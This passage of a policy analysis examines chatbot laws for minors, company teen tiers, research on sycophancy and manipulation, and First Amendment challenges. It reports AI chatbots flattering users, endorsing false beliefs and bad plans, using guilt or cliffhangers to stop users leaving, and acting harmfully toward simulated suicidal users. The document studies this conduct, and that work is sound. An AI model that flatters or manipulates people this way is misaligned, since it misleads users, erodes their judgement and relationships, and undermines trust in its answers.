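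Whether a company applies a rule for teenagers to everyone depends largely on the rule. A two-hour daily limit would cost far more than 5 cents for an adult who uses a chatbot at work. Correcting false beliefs might cost nothing because many adults pay for accuracy, in which case the company has a reason to improve the shared model even without a law. The cost of reducing flattery is somewhere in between. Voters on Chatbot Arena clearly preferred answers that validated users' invalid moral claims, so a company that stops doing this for all users may lose some of them to a more agreeable rival.

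A tier made of instructions and filters doesn't need a second model, so much of its cost is probably testing, which the company has to repeat for each release. OpenAI has published ready-made teen safety policies for other developers, which should make tiers cheaper for small companies too.

Mistakes about age are another drawback of a separate teenage tier. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the system identifies 90 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the adults (these figures are also invented). The teenage tier then contains 90 minors and 45 adults, while 10 minors get the adult version. The company could identify more minors by acting on weaker evidence, but it would also wrongly flag more adults and annoy them.

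The more the adult and teenage versions differ, the more the 10 missed minors matter. A missed 15-year-old loses little if the adult version only has fewer break reminders, but if it offers erotica, the company could face legal action. A company with an unreliable age check therefore has some reason to keep its adult version close to the teenage one. Better age checks remove that reason, so they may reduce the spillover of teenage rules to adults.

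Lawsuits could push companies to apply the same rule to teenagers and adults, but only if adults can win damages for the same behaviour, and SB 1119 gives adults no right to sue over flattery. Having a separate version for teenagers might also create a legal risk, because an injured adult's lawyer could cite it as proof that the company knew how to build something safer.

Child-safety advocates do not necessarily want one version of a chatbot for everyone. When OpenAI announced its teenage product, Common Sense Media called distinct experiences for minors "the right direction", although it doubted that parental controls help most families. Supporting separate versions is reasonable for a children's group, since a 15-year-old and a 50-year-old need different things from a chatbot, but it gives companies little encouragement to improve the adult version.

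### OpenAI's teenage tier

In September 2025, OpenAI committed to treating teenagers differently from adults, writing that ChatGPT's responses to a 15-year-old "should look different" from its responses to an adult. Three months later, it added under-18 principles to the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the general principles still apply to both adults and teenagers. The additions call for extra care with subjects such as self-harm, romantic roleplay, dangerous activities, body image, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

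On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which put stricter limits on how the chatbot relates to teenagers. The company automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). OpenAI's rules for this version prohibit romantic language, anything that fosters emotional dependence, and any suggestion that the chatbot is conscious or can feel. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should also not call itself a friend, and the rollout was worldwide. Teenagers in countries with no chatbot law therefore get these limits too.

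OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes how the company estimates a user's age from signals such as the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT, and how long the account has existed. The system can overrule the date of birth the user gave at sign-up and change its estimate later. An adult who has used the ordinary version for months may receive an email saying their account has moved to the teenage version.

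To leave the teenage tier, the adult can verify their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI then stops predicting their age. An adult who ignores the email can keep using ChatGPT with the teenage protections. Some spillover will therefore come from adults who were never meant to be in the tier but don't mind it enough to leave.

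OpenAI admits that its age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate, so nobody outside the company can estimate how many adults it wrongly flags as minors. In 2025 it promised to choose the under-18 version whenever it wasn't confident about someone's age. But on versions of ChatGPT that carry ads, every adult wrongly flagged costs OpenAI some revenue, because it shows no ads on accounts it predicts belong to minors.

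The announcement of ChatGPT for Teens doesn't mention sycophancy. The under-18 tests that OpenAI now publishes with its models cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. They don't measure whether the chatbot agrees with a teenager's mistakes. The limits on romance and emotional dependence do address manipulation, and they overlap with what California and New York require.

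The study features may do more to reduce false agreement, largely as a side effect. When a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut on homework, ChatGPT can redirect them to Study Mode, which asks guiding questions and checks understanding. The student who thinks America entered the First World War in 1915 might discover the mistake if the chatbot asked them to explain the dates. But the redirect is for homework, so it wouldn't apply to a teenager who wants a verdict on a quarrel with a friend.

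OpenAI's rule against sycophancy applies to all ages. Under the October 27 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the facts in an answer should not change because the user has expressed an opinion. When users ask for a critique, the model should act like "a firm sounding board" and give constructive feedback. This rule is much closer to the accuracy test in AB 1064 than anything in the teenage tier.

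Under another rule for users of every age, the model may not undermine someone's desire for human relationships or start flirting with them. In one of OpenAI's examples of a bad answer, the model tells a lonely user that it wishes it could hold them. In another, it encourages a user who feels like giving up on their friends to rely on the chatbot instead. OpenAI had therefore written versions of several child-safety rules for adults almost a year before California enacted SB 1119.

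These two rules differ in strength. OpenAI gives the rule on human relationships "root" authority, so users and developers who build on its models cannot override it. The sycophancy rule has "user" authority, which makes it a default that developers and users can explicitly change. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and the GPT-4o update showed how far a model can depart from those intentions.

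### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

For a time, OpenAI made ChatGPT more cautious for everyone, including adults, but it treated this as a problem to fix. In October 2025, Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful or enjoyable for many users without such problems. 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* reports that he promised "erotica for verified adults" starting that December. In the same post, he said ChatGPT should act like a friend for users who wanted that. Ten months later, OpenAI ruled out acting like a friend to teenagers.

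OpenAI delayed the adult mode twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that staff, investors and advisors had objected beforehand. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the mode still had no launch date in September and that the existing restrictions still applied to adults who asked for erotica.

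This episode should worry supporters of the child-safety route, because a company that can tell adults from minors can loosen its rules for adults as well as tighten them for minors. OpenAI kept its restrictions on erotica for adults because people in and around the company objected to lifting them, not because a children's law required them. Erotica is not sycophancy, but a company that wants to please adults with a warmer, friendlier chatbot could use an age check in the same way.

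### Companies that exclude minors

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, removed minors from its main product. Fortune (2025) reported on October 29 that, after several lawsuits accusing it of endangering children, the company would end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25. Until then, it would limit these chats to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* says the ban started in the United States before expanding to other countries. Teenagers could instead use Stories, in which they choose how a plot develops.

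The ban protects minors from sycophantic characters if the company knows they are minors, but adults can still talk to the same characters. The lawsuits had alleged that the chats themselves were dangerous, and the company responded by restricting who could have them. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) noted that the announcement raised questions about the age checks and the wider harms of chatbots.

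Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18. At first, it enforced this by asking users to confirm their age at sign-up and reviewing accounts when someone mentioned in a conversation that they were younger. In March, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) still described the rule as dependent on self-reported age. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* describes a newer check on the mobile app, which uses age information that laws in certain US states require app stores to share. In June, Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to allow ID checks "in certain circumstances", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*.

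Some teenagers use Claude anyway, through other companies' products. Anthropic tells organisations that serve minors to add safeguards, such as age verification, because those organisations know best how people use their products. They, rather than Anthropic, have to decide whether to build a tier for teenagers.

Anthropic has no teenage version of Claude, so it works on sycophancy in the model that everyone uses. It started testing for sycophancy in 2022, before Claude's first public release. In tests from late 2025, one Claude model played a user over dozens of exchanges and another graded the replies. The three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic has since released newer models, but the result shows that a company can greatly reduce sycophancy for adults without a child-safety law requiring it.

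A company that uses the same model for everyone also has to choose one level of bluntness. Anthropic asked its models to continue older conversations that might already have become sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 changed course in 37% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. These figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic had not selected only conversations that needed correcting. The company thought they reflected a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and made Opus 4.5 push back less. With a separate tier for teenagers, a company could give them the blunter model and adults the warmer one, and a rule against flattering minors encourages roughly that.

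### Meta and Google

In its statements about teenagers, Meta has addressed dangerous subjects more than sycophancy. In November 2025 it told Education Week that it trained its AIs not to have age-inappropriate discussions with teens about self-harm, suicide or eating disorders, and to direct them to support. In January 2026 it paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it prepared a new version.

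Google lets teenagers use Gemini, and younger children can use it through accounts their parents manage. In September 2025, Common Sense Media judged that the teenage and child versions both looked like the adult Gemini with some safety features added. If so, both groups got whatever sycophancy the adult model had, and any improvement to the adult model would have reached them too.

The table sets out which of these measures apply worldwide and which address sycophancy.

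| Measure | Who it applies to | Where | Does it address sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's general Model Spec | All users | Worldwide | Yes, by default |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Stated or predicted minors | Worldwide | Not directly; it limits romance and emotional dependence |
| Character.AI's chat ban | Minors | United States first, then other countries | Only by ending the chats |
| Anthropic's training of Claude | All users | Worldwide | Yes |
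| Anthropic's age limit | Minors, whom it excludes | Worldwide, with app-store checks in some US states | No |
| Meta's pause on AI characters | Minors | Worldwide | Only by ending the chats |
| Google's versions of Gemini for minors | Minors | Many countries | No specific measure announced |

### What Britain's children's code changed

People who hope that a children's rule in one place will change products everywhere usually cite Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code as a precedent. The code sets privacy and design standards for online services that children are likely to use, and companies had to comply from September 2021. They could either establish users' ages with a certainty that suited the risks or apply the standards to everyone, which is much the same choice that SB 1119 now gives chatbot operators.

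The largest platforms mostly changed their products only for minors, though often worldwide. In August 2021, Google said it would switch off location history for all users under 18, with no option to turn it back on, and stop targeting ads at them by age, gender or interests. YouTube, which Google owns, turned autoplay off by default for 13- to 17-year-olds. Adults kept autoplay, location history and targeted ads.

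Steve Wood, a former deputy head of the British regulator that wrote the code, counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024, in a 2024 report for a research centre at the London School of Economics. The changes peaked in 2021. The timing suggests that the code mattered, but American legislators were also pressing these companies at the time. The count covers changes that the companies announced, not their effects on children.

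The British precedent is therefore good evidence that companies apply children's rules in other countries, but not that they apply them to adults. The comparison with chatbots isn't exact, because a company can set autoplay separately for each account, while a model's tendency to agree is harder to adjust by age. A rule that required companies to reduce that tendency might reach more adults than the British code did, but most of the American laws require measures that a company can switch on for minors alone.

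### No comparison of teenage and adult versions

No published test appears to compare sycophancy in the teenage and adult versions of the same chatbot. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes tests before and after the August launch. The pre-launch tests used accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds, so they can help show whether ChatGPT changed for teenagers but not how it treats adults. Common Sense Media says its earlier assessment of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI also relied on teenage accounts.

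Researchers could compare a chatbot's adult and teenage versions fairly simply by asking both the same questions, each containing a false belief or a bad plan. They would use a verified adult account and a teenage one, with memory off in both. If the adult version wrongly agreed 14% of the time and the teenage version 10%, about 1,000 questions per version would usually be enough to detect the difference. They would have to use the ordinary chat window, because testing the underlying model would leave out each version's instructions and filters.

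The teenage version would not necessarily do better. Telling the chatbot to be supportive because the user is 15 combines a pleasant-sounding value with a user profile, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues linked both to more inappropriate agreement. If this instruction made the chatbot more agreeable, an adult whom OpenAI had wrongly placed in the teenage tier would get fewer declarations of friendship but more bad advice.

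## Are teenagers more vulnerable to flattering and manipulative chatbots than adults?

Chatbot laws for minors and companies' teenage tiers are based on the idea that a 16-year-old needs protection that a 30-year-old doesn't. This may well be true, but no published experiment appears to have compared the harm that the same sycophantic chatbot does to teenagers and adults. The best experiments included only adults, with an average age of around 40, and found effects on ordinary people. Research on teenagers has mostly covered what they use and like.

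"Vulnerable" can mean three things here. Teenagers might be more exposed, in that they spend more time with flattering chatbots. They might be more susceptible, so that the same flattering reply changes their minds more. Or the same change of mind might do them more harm. A 15-year-old who gives up on school because a chatbot praised the idea may be worse off for decades. But an adult can lose things a 15-year-old doesn't have, such as a house or a marriage.

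### What developmental psychology predicts

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, note that young adolescents are highly sensitive to how their peers judge them and are still learning to work out what others think. A chatbot that always approves therefore offers constant approval, which many 13-year-olds want badly and rarely get from classmates. Younger adolescents also tend to know less about AI than older ones do, and they more readily attribute human qualities to chatbots.

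Adolescents are also forming an identity and learning to handle conflict. A teenager whose chatbot takes their side in every quarrel gets little practice at making up. According to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), companion chatbots may help teenagers rehearse difficult conversations, but may also make it easier to avoid the disagreement and mutual responsibility of human relationships.

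Psychologists commonly find that by around 16, people reason about as well as adults when calm, but their self-control in emotional situations keeps improving into their twenties. If this carries over to chatbots, a 17-year-old should be about as good as an adult at spotting a bad argument, but a 20-year-old might still find it unusually hard to leave a chatbot that begs them to stay. Neither finding is a reason to change the rules at 18.

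Developmental theories predict the direction of a difference between teenagers and adults better than its size. Teenagers' sensitivity to their classmates' opinions may not extend fully to chatbots, and teenagers who grew up with chatbots may notice flattery sooner than their parents do. The theories give researchers good reason to test teenagers, but the tests are still needed to establish whether teenagers are more vulnerable and by how much.

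### What one flattering conversation does to adults

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, whose average age was 38. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what that person had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

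After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the critical one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more likely to want to use it again.

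A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to these judgements. Nor did it matter whether the researchers told participants that the reply came from a person or from AI. Many state laws rely on telling users that they are talking to AI, but this result suggests that such a notice is unlikely to protect an adult from bad advice. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants rated the two kinds of chatbot as equally objective, so many of them probably didn't notice that one was being too agreeable.

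The main weakness of these experiments is that the comparison chatbot actively disapproved of what people had done, so we can't separate the effect of endorsement from that of criticism. Experimenters can also exaggerate the problem by using unrealistically sycophantic chatbots. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), another randomised study, tested deliberately sycophantic versions that scored higher on both flattery and agreement than every other model compared. Cheng and colleagues avoided this in their live experiment, where the chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did. But those systems included GPT-4o, and the best current models are less sycophantic.

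The effects held after Cheng and colleagues accounted for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, and they concluded that "almost anyone can be susceptible". Others soon applied the results to children. Sparks (2026), writing in *Education Week*, acknowledged that the research focused on adults but saw "clear implications" for schools. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also cited this Stanford study in its analysis of SB 1119. We can reasonably infer from experiments on 38-year-olds that 15-year-olds are susceptible too, but not that they are worse affected.

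### Why careful reasoning is a poor defence

Adults may seem better protected because they reason more carefully. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that even a perfect reasoner can go wrong if a chatbot selects its evidence to suit the user. They start from Bayes' rule, which describes how to update a belief when new evidence arrives:

P(rule | example) ∝ P(example | rule) × P(rule)

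Suppose someone is trying to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 and thinks "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. The chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example. If that sequence has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one, the narrow rule is now ten times as likely. After three such examples, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of the narrow rule.

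But if the chatbot chose the examples because they fit the user's guess, they are no evidence for it. The user did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumed that the chatbot picked examples impartially. A randomly chosen set of even numbers, such as 14-4-22, would have ruled out the narrow rule.

Batista and Griffiths then tested a version of this game on 557 adults aged 18 to 82, with an average age of 43. The true rule was "any even numbers", and the chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. When the chatbot behaved normally, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and their confidence in their guesses rose by 5 points out of 100. When it gave random even numbers instead, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 57 points. More people dropped out of the random-number group, which may have affected the comparison. The game also lasted only five minutes and had little at stake.

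Of the participants whose chatbot was told to praise them enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. The damage in this task came from the choice of examples, so a ban on excessive praise wouldn't have prevented it.

The mechanism requires only misplaced trust, so it can affect users who aren't immature, biased or in need of approval. Teenagers could still be more susceptible if they trust chatbots more or know less about the subject, but an adult asking about an unfamiliar illness or investment is in much the same position.

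Experiments on political opinions found a similar rise in certainty. Batista and Griffiths describe earlier research in which short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that two of those experiments had 1,019 and 1,183 participants.

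### Three weeks of agreement

Most of this evidence comes from single conversations, but people often talk to the same chatbot for months. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Participants in three groups each talked to a chatbot twelve times about personal matters. The chatbot agreed with the first group, stayed neutral with the second and challenged the third. A fourth group had no chatbot. Including a neutral chatbot allowed the researchers to separate the effect of agreement from the effect of criticism.

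By the end, people with the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different. Unlike participants in the political experiments, they didn't come to see themselves as better than the average person.

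The effects are small, and three weeks is too short to show whether they grow or fade. The chatbot also had no memory of earlier conversations, so the study couldn't measure any extra attachment that memory might create. Still, a small loss of satisfaction could matter if it affects hundreds of millions of users.

In a separate experiment, 500 adults tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly chose it because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to, not because its advice was more useful. Adults therefore can't be relied on to avoid sycophancy when they have a choice.

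### Goodbyes

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied whether companion apps manipulate users who try to leave. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, the researchers classed 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye as manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.AI at 26.5%. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none.

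De Freitas and colleagues then tried the tactics on 1,161 adults with an average age of 42. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. After the polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot said it existed solely for them and begged them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent another 3.6 messages, compared with 0.23 after the polite farewell.

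Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other tactics. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which participants replied to a manipulative message. In about three quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave.

Legislators have paid more attention to guilt than to cliffhangers. A chatbot that uses a cliffhanger to keep a teenager talking may not violate Oregon's rule on guilt, although it might violate a broader ban on discouraging breaks. Guilt could matter more in a relationship that has lasted months, which a 15-minute conversation can't reproduce.

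An extra minute or so of chat does little harm in itself, and these experiments don't show whether minors would stay longer. Weaker self-control might keep a teenager talking. But in about 43% of the conversations the researchers read, the user replied politely to the chatbot's manipulation. Adults have had longer to learn that it is rude to walk away, so a 14-year-old might find it easier to close the app.

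### What research on teenagers has found

Surveys show that many teenagers use chatbots for more than homework. The Assembly committee cites figures suggesting that about half of teenagers use companion chatbots and 11% do so daily. According to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite, nearly a third have talked to AI instead of people about something serious.

However, this exposure doesn't fall at 18. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, 12% of American teenagers and more than 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. Nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked AI for relationship advice, according to another survey in Cheng and colleagues' paper. The surveys asked different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a 22-year-old is at least as likely as a 16-year-old to ask a chatbot about a quarrel.

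Kim and colleagues' experiment with 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 comes closest to comparing age groups directly. Everyone read two conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot spoke like a friend ("I've got your back no matter what happens"). In the other, it gave similar advice but pointed out that AI has no feelings. Among those who expressed a view, 66.8% of the children and 53.4% of the parents preferred the friendly chatbot, while 13.8% of the children and 28.8% of the parents preferred the more impersonal one.

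This difference is real, but it is weak support for drawing a line at 18. More than half the parents preferred the friendly chatbot too. One passage in the paper says the parents chose for their child, but another says they chose for themselves. If they chose for their child, the gap may reflect parental caution rather than a difference in what adults and children find appealing. The experiment also measured preference for a warm style, and a chatbot can be sycophantic or manipulative without being warm.

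Differences among the children may be more informative than the gap between them and their parents. Children who preferred the friendly chatbot were more anxious and had worse family relationships than those who preferred the impersonal one. Their anxiety scores averaged 51, compared with 45 for the other group, on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation. Younger children trusted the friendly chatbot slightly more, but age accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust. A child's circumstances may therefore matter more than a year or two of age.

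Namvarpour and colleagues studied teenagers' Reddit posts about companion chatbots. They used search terms and an AI classifier to find, among 895,600 posts, those that teenagers seemed to have written, and analysed quotations from 3,930 of them. The posts described comfort and help with exploring identity, but also dependence, lost sleep and friendships, and trouble at school. Some users felt guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial.

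These accounts show that serious overreliance exists among teenagers, but not how common it is, because the search favoured posts about attachment and distress. The researchers also had to infer the writers' ages and had no adult posts for comparison. Replika users have described similar guilt, so this reaction probably isn't limited to teenagers.

### Adults at particular risk

People with psychosis may have more to fear from a sycophantic chatbot than most teenagers do. The Assembly committee describes a San Francisco psychiatrist who treated 15 patients who had delusions after long chatbot conversations. It also cites OpenAI data suggesting that about 560,000 of the company's weekly users may show signs of psychosis or mania. Many people who may be prone to delusions are therefore talking to ChatGPT, though this doesn't mean it caused their symptoms.

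The danger comes from a loop in which a chatbot validates someone's strange belief, so they explain it in more detail. The chatbot then uses that detail in its next reply, which makes the belief seem better supported. The committee quotes researchers who call this an "echo chamber of one". Schizophrenia usually begins between the late teens and early thirties, so people lose the protection of a law that stops at 18 just as this risk is rising.

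Lonely adults may also be at risk, although the evidence is less clear. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 adult users of Character.AI. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, and those who did so reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or confided in it a lot. Age made no significant difference to whether adults used it for companionship. But unhappy people may seek out chatbots for company, so the survey can't show that the chatbots made anyone unhappier.

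Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, found that sycophancy affected people with weak and strong social ties about equally. Both findings can be true if lonely people spend more time with companion chatbots but each conversation affects them about as much as it affects anyone else.

Some chatbots may also treat older people worse. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations between chatbots and simulated users in suicidal crisis, ranging from teenagers to elderly people. The highest average was 33.4 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation, when a "bully" character on Character.AI talked to an elderly widow who was planning suicide. Simulated users can't show how a real widow would respond, but the result suggests that the worst chatbot behaviour isn't limited to conversations with young people.

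### Does the evidence support a line at 18?

The United States has roughly twelve adults for every person aged 13 to 17. If both groups used chatbots equally, the average teenager would have to suffer about twelve times as much harm as the average adult for the two groups' total harm to be equal. No study comes close to showing a difference that large. Adults, whom a children's law does not cover, therefore probably suffer most of the harm from sycophancy.

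Another reason to treat children differently, besides total harm, is that most people accept that a state can deny a 14-year-old some bad choices that adults may make. If an adult knowingly picks a flattering chatbot, overriding that choice needs a better justification than it would for a child. This is perhaps the best argument for starting with minors, and it holds even if flattery affects teenagers and adults equally. But it applies less well to false agreement, because someone who asks a chatbot to check a date hasn't chosen to be told that a wrong date is right.

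Researchers could directly test whether teenagers are more susceptible than adults, and the answer might matter to courts deciding whether limits on chatbot speech are justified. Batista and Griffiths' number game takes about five minutes and is unlikely to upset anyone, so 15-year-olds could safely play it with their parents' consent.

The study would have to be large. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the fall in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found, takes around 800 people in two groups. Testing whether the effect is twice as large in teenagers as in adults would take about 3,100 people in four groups. A study can easily be large enough to find an effect but too small to show who feels it most, which is also a reason not to read too much into the lack of a clear difference between lonely and sociable adults.

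If teenagers turned out to be twice as susceptible as adults, that would justify stricter rules for them, but it wouldn't make the effects on adults any smaller.

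## Can these laws survive the First Amendment?

The First Amendment stops the government from "abridging the freedom of speech", and a law against flattering a child regulates words. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a companion-chatbot statute and nobody appears to have challenged one in court, so predictions have to rest on cases about social media, video games, pornography and talk therapy. Judging by those cases, the bans on flattery and opinions are the parts of the New York and California laws most vulnerable to challenge, and they are also the parts closest to a general rule on sycophancy. The rules on memory and sexual content are safer.

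### Whose speech is a chatbot's reply?

A chatbot has no constitutional rights of its own. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein, who observes that toasters and dolphins have none either. But he adds that restricting an AI's speech might violate the rights of human beings, possibly the people who run the company or the people who read the replies.

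The company's claim rests mainly on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, argued that deciding which posts to remove or demote is expression, like a newspaper's choice of articles. The majority largely agreed, at least where a platform applies its own content standards. In a footnote, it left open whether feeds that simply give users whatever they seem to want are also expression. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts.

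Commentators read the decision differently. Kosseff, a legal scholar, stresses Justice Elena Kagan's statement that platforms have First Amendment protection when they create "expressive products". EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* points out that most justices thought a state could still regulate these products for a valid reason, such as competition or consumer choice.

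Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about algorithms that show people "whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like". She also asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions to a large language model. Her description fits sycophancy quite well. When OpenAI's model called a plan to mail ice cream in a cardboard box brilliant, nobody at the company had made that judgment. The model had learned to praise because the company rewarded replies that users liked.

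Barrett was raising questions, though, and no other justice joined her opinion. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, complains that nobody in the case was defending the kind of algorithm she described. In *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, a podcast from the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold calls her opinion "oddly popular, wholly wrong" and argues that the First Amendment protects both algorithms and AI.

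The first ruling on chatbots came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. The company behind Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. Judge Anne Conway let most of them proceed and wrote that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. But she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech.

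Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that Conway declined to decide whether the output was speech. The Assembly committee makes her ruling sound more final than it was by saying she "rejected" the company's defence. The case later settled before she had to decide the question.

Scholars disagree too. Lawrence Lessig argues that at some point a machine's speech stops being attributable to the people who coded it, and Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. Eugene Volokh and his co-authors lean towards protecting AI output, mostly because users have a right to read and use it. The committee also quotes their statement that AI programs "have no self to express", which on its own sounds like support for regulation.

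The users' claim is probably the stronger one. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail, so it did not have to decide whether a foreign government had any. A court could protect a user's right to receive a chatbot's answers in the same way.

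Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Government that if chatbot output had no protection, the government might be able to restrict it by viewpoint. A state could, for example, forbid chatbots from criticising its governor. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing chatbot companies, replied that the output isn't meant to communicate anyone's thoughts. That is a fair point about the company's rights, but it doesn't address the reader's. The committee's staff adopted Sunstein's position that an AI "operating on its own" can be stopped, which seems too confident. Courts will more likely assume that chatbot replies have some protection and then consider how much.

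OpenAI would also have trouble claiming flattery as its own expression, because its published Model Spec tells its models not to be sycophantic. It could still argue that the state has no business enforcing the company's own rules for how its models respond.

### Content or product design?

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its message. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and few laws pass. If a law regulates something else and affects speech only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny. The state must then show that the law serves an important interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

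New York's legislators called the twelve features forbidden by S9051B "design features", but they defined most of them by what the chatbot says, and a court will look past the label. A useful test is whether an official has to read a reply to know if it broke the law. Officials would have to read replies to enforce the rules on flattery and opinions, but mostly not to enforce the limit on using old personal information.

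The best precedent for treating sycophancy as design is a ruling about social media feeds. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block key parts of SB 976, California's law against "addictive" feeds for minors. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and YouTube had relied on *Moody*. Davila agreed that moderation can be expressive, because banning posts about self-harm involves a value judgement. But he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

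A sycophantic chatbot reflects its user's views in much the same way. If a user thinks a friend has betrayed them, the chatbot agrees, and it would probably have agreed with the friend too. On Davila's reasoning, the chatbot's agreement doesn't express the company's opinion of the quarrel.

The comparison is limited because a feed arranges posts that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot composes sentences, which look more like speech. More importantly, SB 976 regulates how a platform selects posts, regardless of their content, while New York's flattery clause prohibits certain statements, however the model came to produce them. A law closer to Davila's reasoning would restrict the training signal, for example by forbidding operators to reward a model for thumbs-up clicks or longer sessions. An official could enforce it without reading any conversations or knowing anyone's age. It would miss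 sycophancy that comes from paid raters or AI judges, but it would be much easier to defend as a rule about a product.

### Praise, criticism and *Chiles v. Salazar*

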